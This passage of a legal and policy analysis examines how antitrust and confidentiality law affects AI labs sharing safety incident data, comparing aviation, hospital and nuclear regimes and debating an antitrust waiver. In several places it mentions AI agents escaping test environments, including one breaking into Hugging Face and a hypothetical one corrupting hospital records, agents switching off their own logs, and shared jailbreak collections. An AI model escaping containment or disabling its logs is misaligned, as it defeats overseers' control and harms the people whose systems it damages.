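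An antitrust claim concerns what firms agreed to do, so an unlawful agreement remains unlawful even if the minutes of the meeting are secret. If two airlines used a confidential safety meeting to fix next summer's fares, a plaintiff could still question the people who attended and compare the fares the airlines charged afterward.

The statutes deal with four other risks, and no industry has full protection against all of them.

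| Risk to the firm | Aviation | Hospitals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks an agency for the record under a freedom-of-information law | The FAA must refuse, if the record qualifies | The agency must refuse | The NRC may refuse |
| A plaintiff demands the record in a lawsuit (discovery) | Limited protection for the FAA's copy, uncertain protection for the airline's | Strong protection | No special protection |
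| The regulator uses the record to punish the firm | FAA rules restrict this for some programmes | The record is inadmissible in civil and administrative cases | No special protection |
| Competitors see the record | They see industry figures without airlines' names | They can see lessons without hospitals' names | INPO sends its reports to all members |

### Aviation

In 1996, Congress protected voluntary reports to the FAA. In *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), which set out the rules for carrying out that law, the FAA explained that airlines had been reluctant to hand over flight data because they feared it would be made public.

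Section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Protection of voluntarily submitted information*) bars the FAA from disclosing safety information that a firm has volunteered. The bar applies once the agency finds that disclosure would discourage similar reports, that such reports help it do its job, and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety and security duties.

The FAA makes these findings under Part 193 of its regulations. Suppose an airline reports that its crews keep misreading a taxiway sign. If the FAA has designated that type of report as protected, the FAA must refuse freedom-of-information requests for it. Another agency can receive the report only after promising in writing to protect it, according to *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. But if an FAA inspector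 notices the same problem, Part 193 does not protect the inspector's notes.

A 2012 law, now section 44735 of title 49, bars the FAA from publicly disclosing information that firms volunteer through certain programmes. These programmes include flight-data monitoring and voluntary reporting by pilots, and the ban also covers ASIAS studies based on them. It does not cover information that no longer identifies the people or companies that supplied it. In 2024 Congress extended the 1996 ban to outside parties that receive information from the FAA. It also gave the agency 180 days to review how both laws protect its voluntary programmes.

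These laws mainly control what the FAA does with its copy. If someone subpoenas that copy, the FAA asks the airline whether it objects, and releases the information only if it and the airline agree or a court orders it. But a crash victim's lawyer can ask the airline for the airline's own copy, and courts have disagreed about whether the airline can refuse. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for American Airlines' pilot reports after a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one after a Comair crash at Lexington.

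A separate FAA rule generally keeps data from approved flight-data programmes out of enforcement cases, except where the conduct was criminal or deliberate. Without that rule, an airline could still face a fine based on data that is protected from public disclosure.

### Hospitals

Hospitals have the strongest protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send safety reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise hospitals on avoiding the same mistakes. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which the U.S. Code defines to include reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it, if they could improve care.

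Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The patient's lawyer can obtain the medical chart, because the Act does not cover original records, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy. But if the hospital writes the organisation an analysis of why the infusion pump accepted the dose, that analysis is privileged. The lawyer cannot obtain it through a subpoena, discovery or a freedom-of-information request, or use it as evidence in a civil case.

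The privilege applies in federal civil cases generally, so it would also hinder an antitrust plaintiff who wanted to see what hospitals had told each other about drug errors. It probably would not cover a survey of nurses' pay that hospitals exchanged through the same organisation, because it protects only material related to patient safety or the quality of care.

The U.S. Code sets out the limits of the protection and the penalties for breaking it:

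- Criminal cases. A judge can allow the use of work product after examining it privately. The judge must find that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.
- Leaks. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a hospital, patient or reporter, in breach of the Act, faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure.
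- Employees. A hospital may not dismiss or otherwise penalise a member of staff for reporting in good faith.
- Accreditors. A body that accredits hospitals may not require them to reveal what they told a patient safety organisation.

### Nuclear power

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request. Nuclear operators rely on a general exception, Exemption 4, which lets an agency withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that it obtained from a person.

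The leading nuclear case is the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). INPO compiled reports on plant events from candid comments by plant employees. It gave the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC to release them.

Under the court's 1974 test, business information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. A utility with a local monopoly would have struggled to show competitive harm. The court voted seven to four to apply that test only to information that firms had to supply. Information they volunteered would be confidential if they did not customarily release it to the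 public. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 1993, as the Justice Department reported at the time.

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue its own warning because INPO had already alerted the industry. Unlike the NRC's warnings, INPO's were not public, so the public may not have known about those problems.

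The Supreme Court replaced the competitive-harm test for confidentiality in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from customers using food stamps. The trial court found that releasing the figures could do the stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

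The decision changed little for INPO's voluntary reports, which already met a similar standard. It mattered more for information that firms are required to supply, because the Court saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for that information. An AI lab could therefore claim the exemption for a compulsory incident report without proving that it would lose business if the report were released.

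The Court did not decide whether a government promise of secrecy is always necessary. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, so that a firm could not hide a record just because it was embarrassing. One of the two, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, had written the dissent in *Critical Mass*.

Exemption 4 is weaker than the aviation and hospital laws in other ways. It lets an agency withhold a record but does not itself require it to, although a separate criminal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets and some other business information without legal authority. Since 2016, agencies have also had to consider whether release would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law bars disclosure. The exemption also does not stop the NRC from acting on what it reads,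 or a plaintiff from asking INPO for INPO's copy.

### Secret from the public, visible to competitors

Secrecy encourages firms to report problems, but sharing information only among competitors looks worse under antitrust law than sharing it with customers too. In *Todd*, the court counted it against the oil companies that their employees never saw the pay surveys. Labs that privately learn of a competitor's failed safety test would have a similar advantage over their customers.

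Publishing everything would remove that advantage, but a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish until the labs have fixed it, and a pilot who expects to read about his mistake in a newspaper may not report it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* similarly warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

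Removing firms' names lets a safety body publish a lesson without exposing whoever reported it. The aviation and hospital laws both allow this. The 2012 aviation ban does not cover data without names, and a patient safety organisation can publish work product that no longer identifies a hospital, patient or reporter, so it could warn everyone that a certain pump accepts overdoses. The published version loses its privilege, but the original analysis keeps it.

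Publishing data without names also helps under the *Todd* factors, but it works less well in a small industry. Federal antitrust guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, offered a rough test for surveys of prices and costs. An outsider had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five firms had to contribute to each figure, and no firm could account for more than 25% of it. Six labs would meet the five-firm minimum, but if they reported 40 incidents and one lab accounted for 12, its 30% share would exceed the limit. The guidance didn't concern accidents, but the example shows how easily one lab could dominate a figure.

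Labs could reduce these problems by privately sharing only the urgent details engineers need for a repair, and publishing an anonymous account once the danger has passed.

Confidentiality can also make it harder for firms to defend a lawful exchange of information. Minutes that record a discussion of drug errors would help hospitals accused of discussing prices. But if the minutes are patient safety work product, the hospitals generally cannot use them as evidence in a civil case unless every hospital identified in the minutes gives permission.

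### What covers AI safety data now

Labs can agree by contract to keep each other's information secret and use it only for safety work, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have done since March 2025. A lab that broke such a contract might owe damages, but the contract cannot override a subpoena or bind an agency that didn't sign it.

Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A description of how a lab trains its models could easily qualify. The mere fact that a model gave dangerous instructions is less likely to qualify, especially if users can reproduce the result. A lab can sue someone who steals or misuses its secret, but a judge in another lawsuit can still order the lab to produce it, usually with limits on who may read it.

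If a lab volunteers a report to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, Exemption 4 probably allows the Commerce Department to refuse a freedom-of-information request for it. The lab would have to show that it had kept the report private and that the information was commercial or financial. That should be possible for a report about a product it sells, but Congress has not settled the question for AI as it did for voluntary aviation reports.

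A 2002 law gives more protection to information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It applies when a firm voluntarily submits the information to the Department of Homeland Security and expressly asks for protection. The department then cannot release the information under the Freedom of Information Act. If the firm acted in good faith, neither agencies nor private parties may use the submission directly in a civil suit without the firm's written consent. The law could cover a report of an AI agent's attack on a power company. It is less likely to cover a report of a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, and a report sent only to CAISI would not qualify. The 2015 cyber-sharing law also protects some information, but only about cyber threats and defences.

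State laws protect some compulsory reports from public-records requests. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent harm. According to the state legislature's summary of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters, California's public-records law exempts reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from a lab's internal use of its models, and reports by certain employees.

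Despite these exemptions, the state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law directs officials to consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety, but the article doesn't describe a ban on using the reports to penalise the lab.

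New York's RAISE Act will work similarly from January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the new AI office must consider sending incident reports to the state attorney general, as appropriate. Reports it passes to another government body stay exempt from New York's public-records law.

Both states also plan to publish lessons from incidents in anonymised annual reports. California must begin issuing its reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's reports start a year later and must also combine the incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Because there are so few frontier labs, officials may have to leave out technical details to prevent readers from identifying the labs.

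### One incident report, from lab to court

Suppose that in January 2027 an AI agent escapes from a lab's test environment and corrupts a hospital's appointment records. The lab's engineers write a 20-page report on how it happened.

While the report stays inside the lab, trade-secret law and employees' contracts discourage leaks. A lawyer's advice about the incident is privileged, but a report that engineers wrote to repair the system generally is not, even if they sent a copy to the lawyer.

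The lab then warns a competitor whose agents use similar software. A contract can bar the competitor from using the report to improve its sales pitch or passing it to journalists, but the competitor will still know what it has learned about the first lab's product plans. The lab should therefore remove launch dates and customers' names before sending the report. If the lab includes its lawyers' advice, it may lose the privilege for that advice.

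Next, the lab reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. A journalist cannot obtain that report under the state's public-records law. But if the office sends a copy to a federal agency, federal law governs requests for that copy. The agency could invoke Exemption 4, but it might not itself have promised the lab confidentiality, and *Argus Leader* left open whether the exemption requires such a promise. The report could also prompt California's attorney general to investigate whether the lab had followed its published safety framework, and nothing in the public-records exemption would prevent that.

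The lab might send another copy to the Department of Homeland Security and request protection under the 2002 law, since hospitals are critical infrastructure. That would protect the department's copy, but probably not the engineers' original report, which the lab wrote for its own use.

Finally, the hospital sues the lab for the damage. In federal court, it can demand information that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The engineers' report would usually qualify, and so might the version the lab sent to its competitor. The lab could ask the judge to restrict the documents to lawyers and experts, but the public may be able to see them if they become evidence at trial. A customer who later claimed that the two labs had used their warnings to coordinate launch dates could request those same warnings in an antitrust case.

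If the hospital had also analysed the accident for its patient safety organisation, that analysis would be privileged in the hospital's lawsuit against the lab, but the lab would probably have to hand over its own analysis.

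## Do AI labs need antitrust protection to cooperate on safety?

Frontier AI labs already warn each other about dangerous flaws without a general antitrust exemption, and several current and former enforcers say the law leaves room for this. Clearer guidance would probably make the labs less hesitant. But agreements about when to release models or how fast to develop them probably do need a change in the law, and critics of the labs' request object to these most.

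### What the labs already share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since its launch in July 2023, its mandate has included setting up secure ways to share safety information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to do so, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories:

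- Vulnerabilities. These are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats. These are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and how the attack works.
- Capabilities of concern. These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

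The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tried a simpler form of sharing, in which it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

By February 2026 members had shared information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum said its procedures ensure antitrust compliance, but very few details about how the sharing works are public, as Felstead noted in his 2025 paper. Outsiders can't tell how often members send warnings, or whether they remove launch dates before sending them.

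Capabilities of concern are probably the most sensitive category under antitrust law. When a lab reports that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, competitors also learn how far the lab's research has advanced, whereas a jailbreak report describes a fault, usually in a product that customers already use.

The agreement covers only Forum members, which do not include SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, or any startup. A lab outside the Forum has to find for itself flaws that its largest competitors learn about from each other, and it could complain that this puts it at a disadvantage. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

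### Why members stopped short on distillation

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large campaigns by Chinese labs to copy their models this way, as Schnabel and Crane explain in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to four to six months. He said members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

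Identifying distillation is the easier activity to defend. Suppose one network runs 900 accounts, 300 at each of three labs. Each lab might miss the pattern among its own 300, but together the labs could find it by comparing coded fingerprints of the prompts or where the accounts connect from. Each lab could then decide for itself whether to close the accounts.

Countering distillation could involve joint decisions. If the labs all agreed not to serve a certain customer, the customer might call it a group boycott, like the one that cut off Harold Silver's telephone lines. The labs might also agree to offer their newest models only to trusted partners at first, because a Chinese lab that could not access one model could copy another. Schnabel and Crane accept that such an agreement could resemble an output restriction, which is potentially illegal per se.

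But some countermeasures involve no such agreement. For example, one lab could show another how to detect copying and let it decide how to respond. If members avoided even that conversation, their lawyers were probably being more cautious than the law requires. Meserole's testimony is good evidence that antitrust concerns limited what members discussed, but it does not show that the discussions they avoided would have been illegal.

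### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that the US government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but need not take part in the labs' talks on shared standards and limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

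That wording leaves the scope of the request unclear. A waiver for conversations might protect an exchange of warnings but not an agreement to limit training. In October, Law360 reported a much broader request that would let labs coordinate a slowdown. A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would also leave customers free to sue, unless a statute let the agencies waive that right.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

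Schnabel and Crane base their case for protection largely on how companies make legal decisions. An engineer who finds a flaw in several labs' models may need to contact the other labs within hours. The company's lawyers first have to consider what the engineer will disclose, to whom and why. They can't be sure that antitrust law allows the disclosure, and a busy engineer may decide that asking isn't worth the trouble. The obstacle is bigger for startups, which have fewer lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival labs.

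Some of the evidence for this is hard to check because it comes from off-the-record remarks by lab employees. The labs' public statements are easier to verify, but the labs benefit from legal protection whether or not they need it. Schnabel and Crane also have a stake, because they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the Schiff–Banks bill to exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs from cooperating.

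Felstead also thinks that legal uncertainty deters cooperation, but he thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing, incident sharing and joint development of models for safety research. He notes that the antitrust agencies don't open an investigation merely because competitors work together.

He is more pessimistic about a coordinated pause. A lab that stops alone mostly hands the lead to a competitor. In 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked every lab to pause training for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause would be credible only if the labs made commitments, checked each other's compliance and punished anyone who broke the agreement. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

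### The case against a waiver

Opponents of a waiver claim that the law already allows safety cooperation. They also claim that some of what the labs call safety cooperation should stay illegal.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, made only the first claim. He said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that they did not need a waiver for this. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. His statement counts against the view that antitrust law prevents the labs from talking, but it does not establish that every agreement they might reach would be legal.

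Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Mondaq describes him as wary of an exemption that might shelter cartel-like conduct.

Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws outside antitrust already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contain no exemption for AI. If those laws give each lab enough reason to be careful, the labs have less need to restrain each other. But Amodei argues in his essay that commercial incentives can push labs into a race to the bottom, which is a reason to doubt that those laws are enough.

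FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to the combination of requests, telling an audience at Georgetown University on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Suppose a new law required $50 million of safety testing for each model, and an exemption let the four largest labs decide together what the tests should include. Those labs could afford the tests and might design them around their own methods, while a startup might be unable to enter the market. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion and that the President would set the administration's AI policy, The Indian Express reported.

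Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own reason to oppose them, but a joint standard could exclude firms like Cohere.

These objections lead to different remedies. Guidance may be enough to reassure labs about an exchange the law already allows, but guidance approving an agreement that should remain illegal would be as harmful as an exemption. Kanter's remarks about legitimate collaboration therefore don't help a lab that wants to agree with other labs to slow development, and Ferguson's remarks about barriers to entry are not a reason to be suspicious of a jailbreak warning.

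In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes antitrust experts' answers to a question about labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common view was that these labs need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One contributor feared that agencies and courts would start weighing lost competition against benefits such as safety, a trade-off that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids them to consider. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber selected the experts and gave no count of their answers, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many lawyers hold each view.

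### The Justice Department's offer

In September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Antitrust Division, invited the labs to bring their concerns to the department. He said that anyone from a frontier lab who wanted to come "would get a meeting", and suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety.

His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had been less encouraging. In April, while acting head of the division, Assefi said he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

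A lab could learn from a meeting which details worry the department, but the meeting would not protect it from a lawsuit. If the official who gave an informal assurance left, a successor might also not honor it. President Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Guidance the agencies could give

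The closest precedent is a joint statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. Some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies replied that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The statement concerned technical details, such as malware signatures, not prices, customers or business plans.

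The same reasoning applies well to a jailbreak report, but not to release dates or the pace of development, because those determine what customers can buy and when.

The 2014 statement did not settle the question even for cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on sharing cybersecurity information 20 months later, in 2015. Schnabel and Crane think that law may have changed little about what companies could legally do, but made them much more certain of it.

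The agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason, and described two "safety zones" for agreements they would normally leave alone:

- Market share. The collaborating companies together had no more than 20% of any affected market.
- Research. At least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for the joint one.

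Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier labs. Six leading labs would probably exceed the 20% limit together, and might struggle to name three independent efforts comparable to their own. The withdrawal therefore took away some general reassurance, but probably not a safe harbour they could have used.

Work on a replacement began in 2026. Assefi said in March that the government wanted to give businesses clearer guidance on collaboration (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The two agencies then asked for public comments, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, urged them to cover AI security. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance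 on AI safety.

Neither agency appears to have published new guidance by early December. The experts who answered the Chamber's November question were still asking for it.

Meanwhile, a lab can request a business review letter, as the STARS nuclear operators did. It describes a planned arrangement, and the Justice Department generally gives one of three answers:

- It does not currently intend to sue.
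- It declines to say what it would do.
- It will sue if the plan goes ahead.

The FTC offers a similar service through advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, which is too slow for an engineer who finds a nerve-agent jailbreak and wants to warn competitors the next day. They could work better for a standing arrangement. The Forum could submit its rules for review once, and members could then send urgent warnings as long as they stayed within what the department had reviewed.

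When he wrote his paper, Felstead knew of no lab that had asked for a letter. He suggests that labs may fear the second answer, which would leave them less certain than before and worried about an investigation. The department could reduce that fear by inviting requests.

The research statute that limits damages for joint ventures guarantees companies the rule of reason only when they are making or performing a contract. Two labs could sign a contract for a planned series of joint tests, but engineers who need to discuss an unexpected flaw may not have time to wait for one.

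### Why guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit

Guidance covers only an agency's own power to sue, so customers, competitors and state attorneys general can still bring a case. A judge may find the agency's reasoning persuasive but is free to disagree. The agency can also change its position, as it did when it withdrew the guidelines.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

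The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, according to a longer version of the Los Angeles Times article (Huamani, 2026). That month, senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

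The plaintiffs object to the labs restraining themselves collectively, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and the reported statements don't set a date or a limit on training. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement caused their loss.

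Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers. If five million subscribers each lost $10 in value, they would lose $50 million in total, and treble damages would be $150 million. A letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. But their reported complaint is about a slowdown, not the warnings that labs exchange through the Forum.

### Where the two sides really disagree

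The table sorts the four test cases by how far supporters and critics of a waiver disagree about them, starting with the least disputed.

| Test case | Disagreement about what the law allows now | Disagreement about what it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report | Small. Both sides think a narrow technical warning is probably lawful | Very small |
| Pooled incident record | Small in principle, but the details matter | Small, if the record leaves out business plans |
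| Common release test | Considerable. It depends on who writes the test and whom it excludes | Considerable |
| Joint delay | Fairly small. Both sides see a serious risk that it is illegal | Very large |

The remaining dispute over threat reports is how much reassurance the labs need to share them. Chemical companies have shared accounts of accidents for decades without statutory antitrust protection, which suggests that AI labs could too. But the labs have less experience of working together and may have only hours to send a warning. Guidance that specifically mentioned jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities would provide much of the reassurance they need, and a statute would also protect them from private suits.

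A pooled incident record has received little attention in the public debate. Incident reports can resemble the technical information in the 2014 statement, so the two sides might agree on a pooled record with delayed entries and a trusted intermediary.

They disagree more about a common release test. One of the Chamber's contributors thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

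People disagree about the joint delay more on policy than on law. In a sympathetic example from Schnabel and Crane, several labs might be willing to give the government 90 days of early access to a new model, instead of the 30 in the June executive order, but each could fear that a competitor would use the extra two months to launch first. An agreement to wait together would remove that fear and give officials more time to find dangers. It would also keep new models from customers for longer, and the labs rather than the government would set the length of the delay.

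## Could government AI safety institutes act as the trusted intermediary?

A government institute could collect safety data from rival labs and return findings that they can't trace to one another. The American and British institutes already test several labs' models, but neither appears to pass one lab's findings to another. Sharing data through an institute would lower the labs' antitrust risk but not make them immune, and with only five or six labs in the pool, little detail could stay anonymous.

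### What an intermediary does

MITRE does this work for American airlines through ASIAS. For AI labs, the process could go as follows:

1. Each lab signs its own agreement with the intermediary and sends its incident reports there, never to another lab.
2. The intermediary removes the names of labs, models, customers and staff, along with details that would give them away, such as a launch date.
3. It combines the reports, for example by counting how many incidents had the same cause.
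4. It holds the results back until they reveal nothing about current business plans.
5. It checks whether a lab could work out a rival's figures by subtracting its own, and withholds any result that fails.
6. It sends every lab the same findings, and publishes them if that is safe.

These steps address several of the *Todd* factors: how old the data are, whether they identify a firm, who sees them and whether the firms meet.

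The intermediary still sees everything, so the labs have to trust it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks in October 2026 about outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs feared that these evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one proposal would bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. The same rule would make it hard for an intermediary to compare the labs, as its job requires. An institute could assign a separate team to each lab and give another group of analysts only anonymized reports to compare.

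Software may also reduce the need for trust. In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, announced work with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets researchers analyse data that stay on their owner's computers. The project is about evaluating AI models, but a similar system could count incidents without collecting the full reports.

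### When the middleman carries an agreement

Competitors can make an illegal agreement without speaking to each other if a middleman carries their promises back and forth. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The middleman is the hub, its separate dealings with each firm are the spokes, and the agreement between the firms is the rim.

The retailer Toys "R" Us was the hub in a well-known case. In the 1990s it persuaded several large toy makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to stop selling warehouse clubs the same toys it stocked. Each maker feared losing sales if its rivals kept supplying the clubs, so Toys "R" Us assured each one that the others were joining in. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the retailer in 2000.

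An institute could also become the go-between for an agreement among competing labs. Suppose an official tells one lab that a competitor will hold back its next model until March if the lab does too, and then takes the lab's acceptance to the competitor. The two labs have then agreed to a joint delay. If the official instead tells both labs that a flaw in common training software lets AI agents switch off their own logs, each lab can decide separately what to do. The institute should therefore pass on facts about hazards, but never a lab's plans or its conditions for acting.

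Plaintiffs could not sue a federal institute for acting as the hub, because antitrust law does not apply to the federal government itself. They could still sue the labs, and an official's encouragement would not make the labs immune, just as it did not make the oil companies immune in *Socony-Vacuum*.

### The 1996 limits, applied to six labs

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) set the now-withdrawn limits for health-care surveys. An outsider, which could be a government agency, had to manage the survey. The data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to draw on at least five contributors, none with a share above 25%. The results also had to keep recipients from working out what a particular provider charged or paid. The Department and the Commission did not treat other surveys as automatically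 illegal, and offered to answer a provider's request for advice within 90 days of receiving the necessary information.

Suppose six labs report the following incidents to an institute for January to March.

| Lab | Jailbreaks | Agents escaping a test environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 5 |
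| All | 42 | 8 | 50 |

The total of 50 meets the numerical limits because six labs contributed and the largest share from any one lab is 22%. The 42 jailbreaks also meet them, with a largest share of 21%. The eight escapes do not, because Lab A accounts for five, or 63%.

If the institute withheld only the number of escapes, anyone could calculate it by subtracting the 42 jailbreaks from the total of 50. Lab A, which had five of the eight escapes, would then know that competitors had the other three. If Lab B had already publicly admitted to one escape, Lab A might guess that all three were Lab B's. The institute would also have to withhold either the total or the number of jailbreaks.

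Weighting incidents by severity would make the figures more useful, but it could push even the total over the limit. If an escape counted for five points and a jailbreak for one, Lab A would have 31 of the 82 points, or 38%.

A pool of five labs would be even more fragile. If Lab F left, Lab A's share of all incidents would rise to 24%, and one more incident at Lab A would push it to 26%. If a second lab left, there would be too few contributors for any statistic.

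Written accounts are even harder to disguise than numbers. Chicken buyers have alleged that American meat processors could recognise each other's plants in reports by Agri Stats, a data company, although the reports left out names. An AI incident may be easier to recognise. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI software. OpenAI admitted responsibility that month, so readers could identify it from an account of the incident even if its name were removed.

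### Why a delay can defeat the purpose

In the example, data from the end of March would not be more than three months old until July. If the institute released the whole quarter's figures together, the labs would wait six months to learn about an incident from early January. By then a lab might have replaced the model involved, or criminals might have used the same jailbreak on competitors' models. Disclosure is already slow. CNA reported that labs often revealed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards.

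Older figures can still show trends, such as whether escapes are becoming more common. A shorter delay may also be defensible for AI labs, because the agencies designed the three-month rule for prices and pay. The Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy* was more lenient about some information that did not concern fees, at least when competing providers jointly gave it to a purchaser. That supports publishing safety findings more than circulating them privately among competitors.

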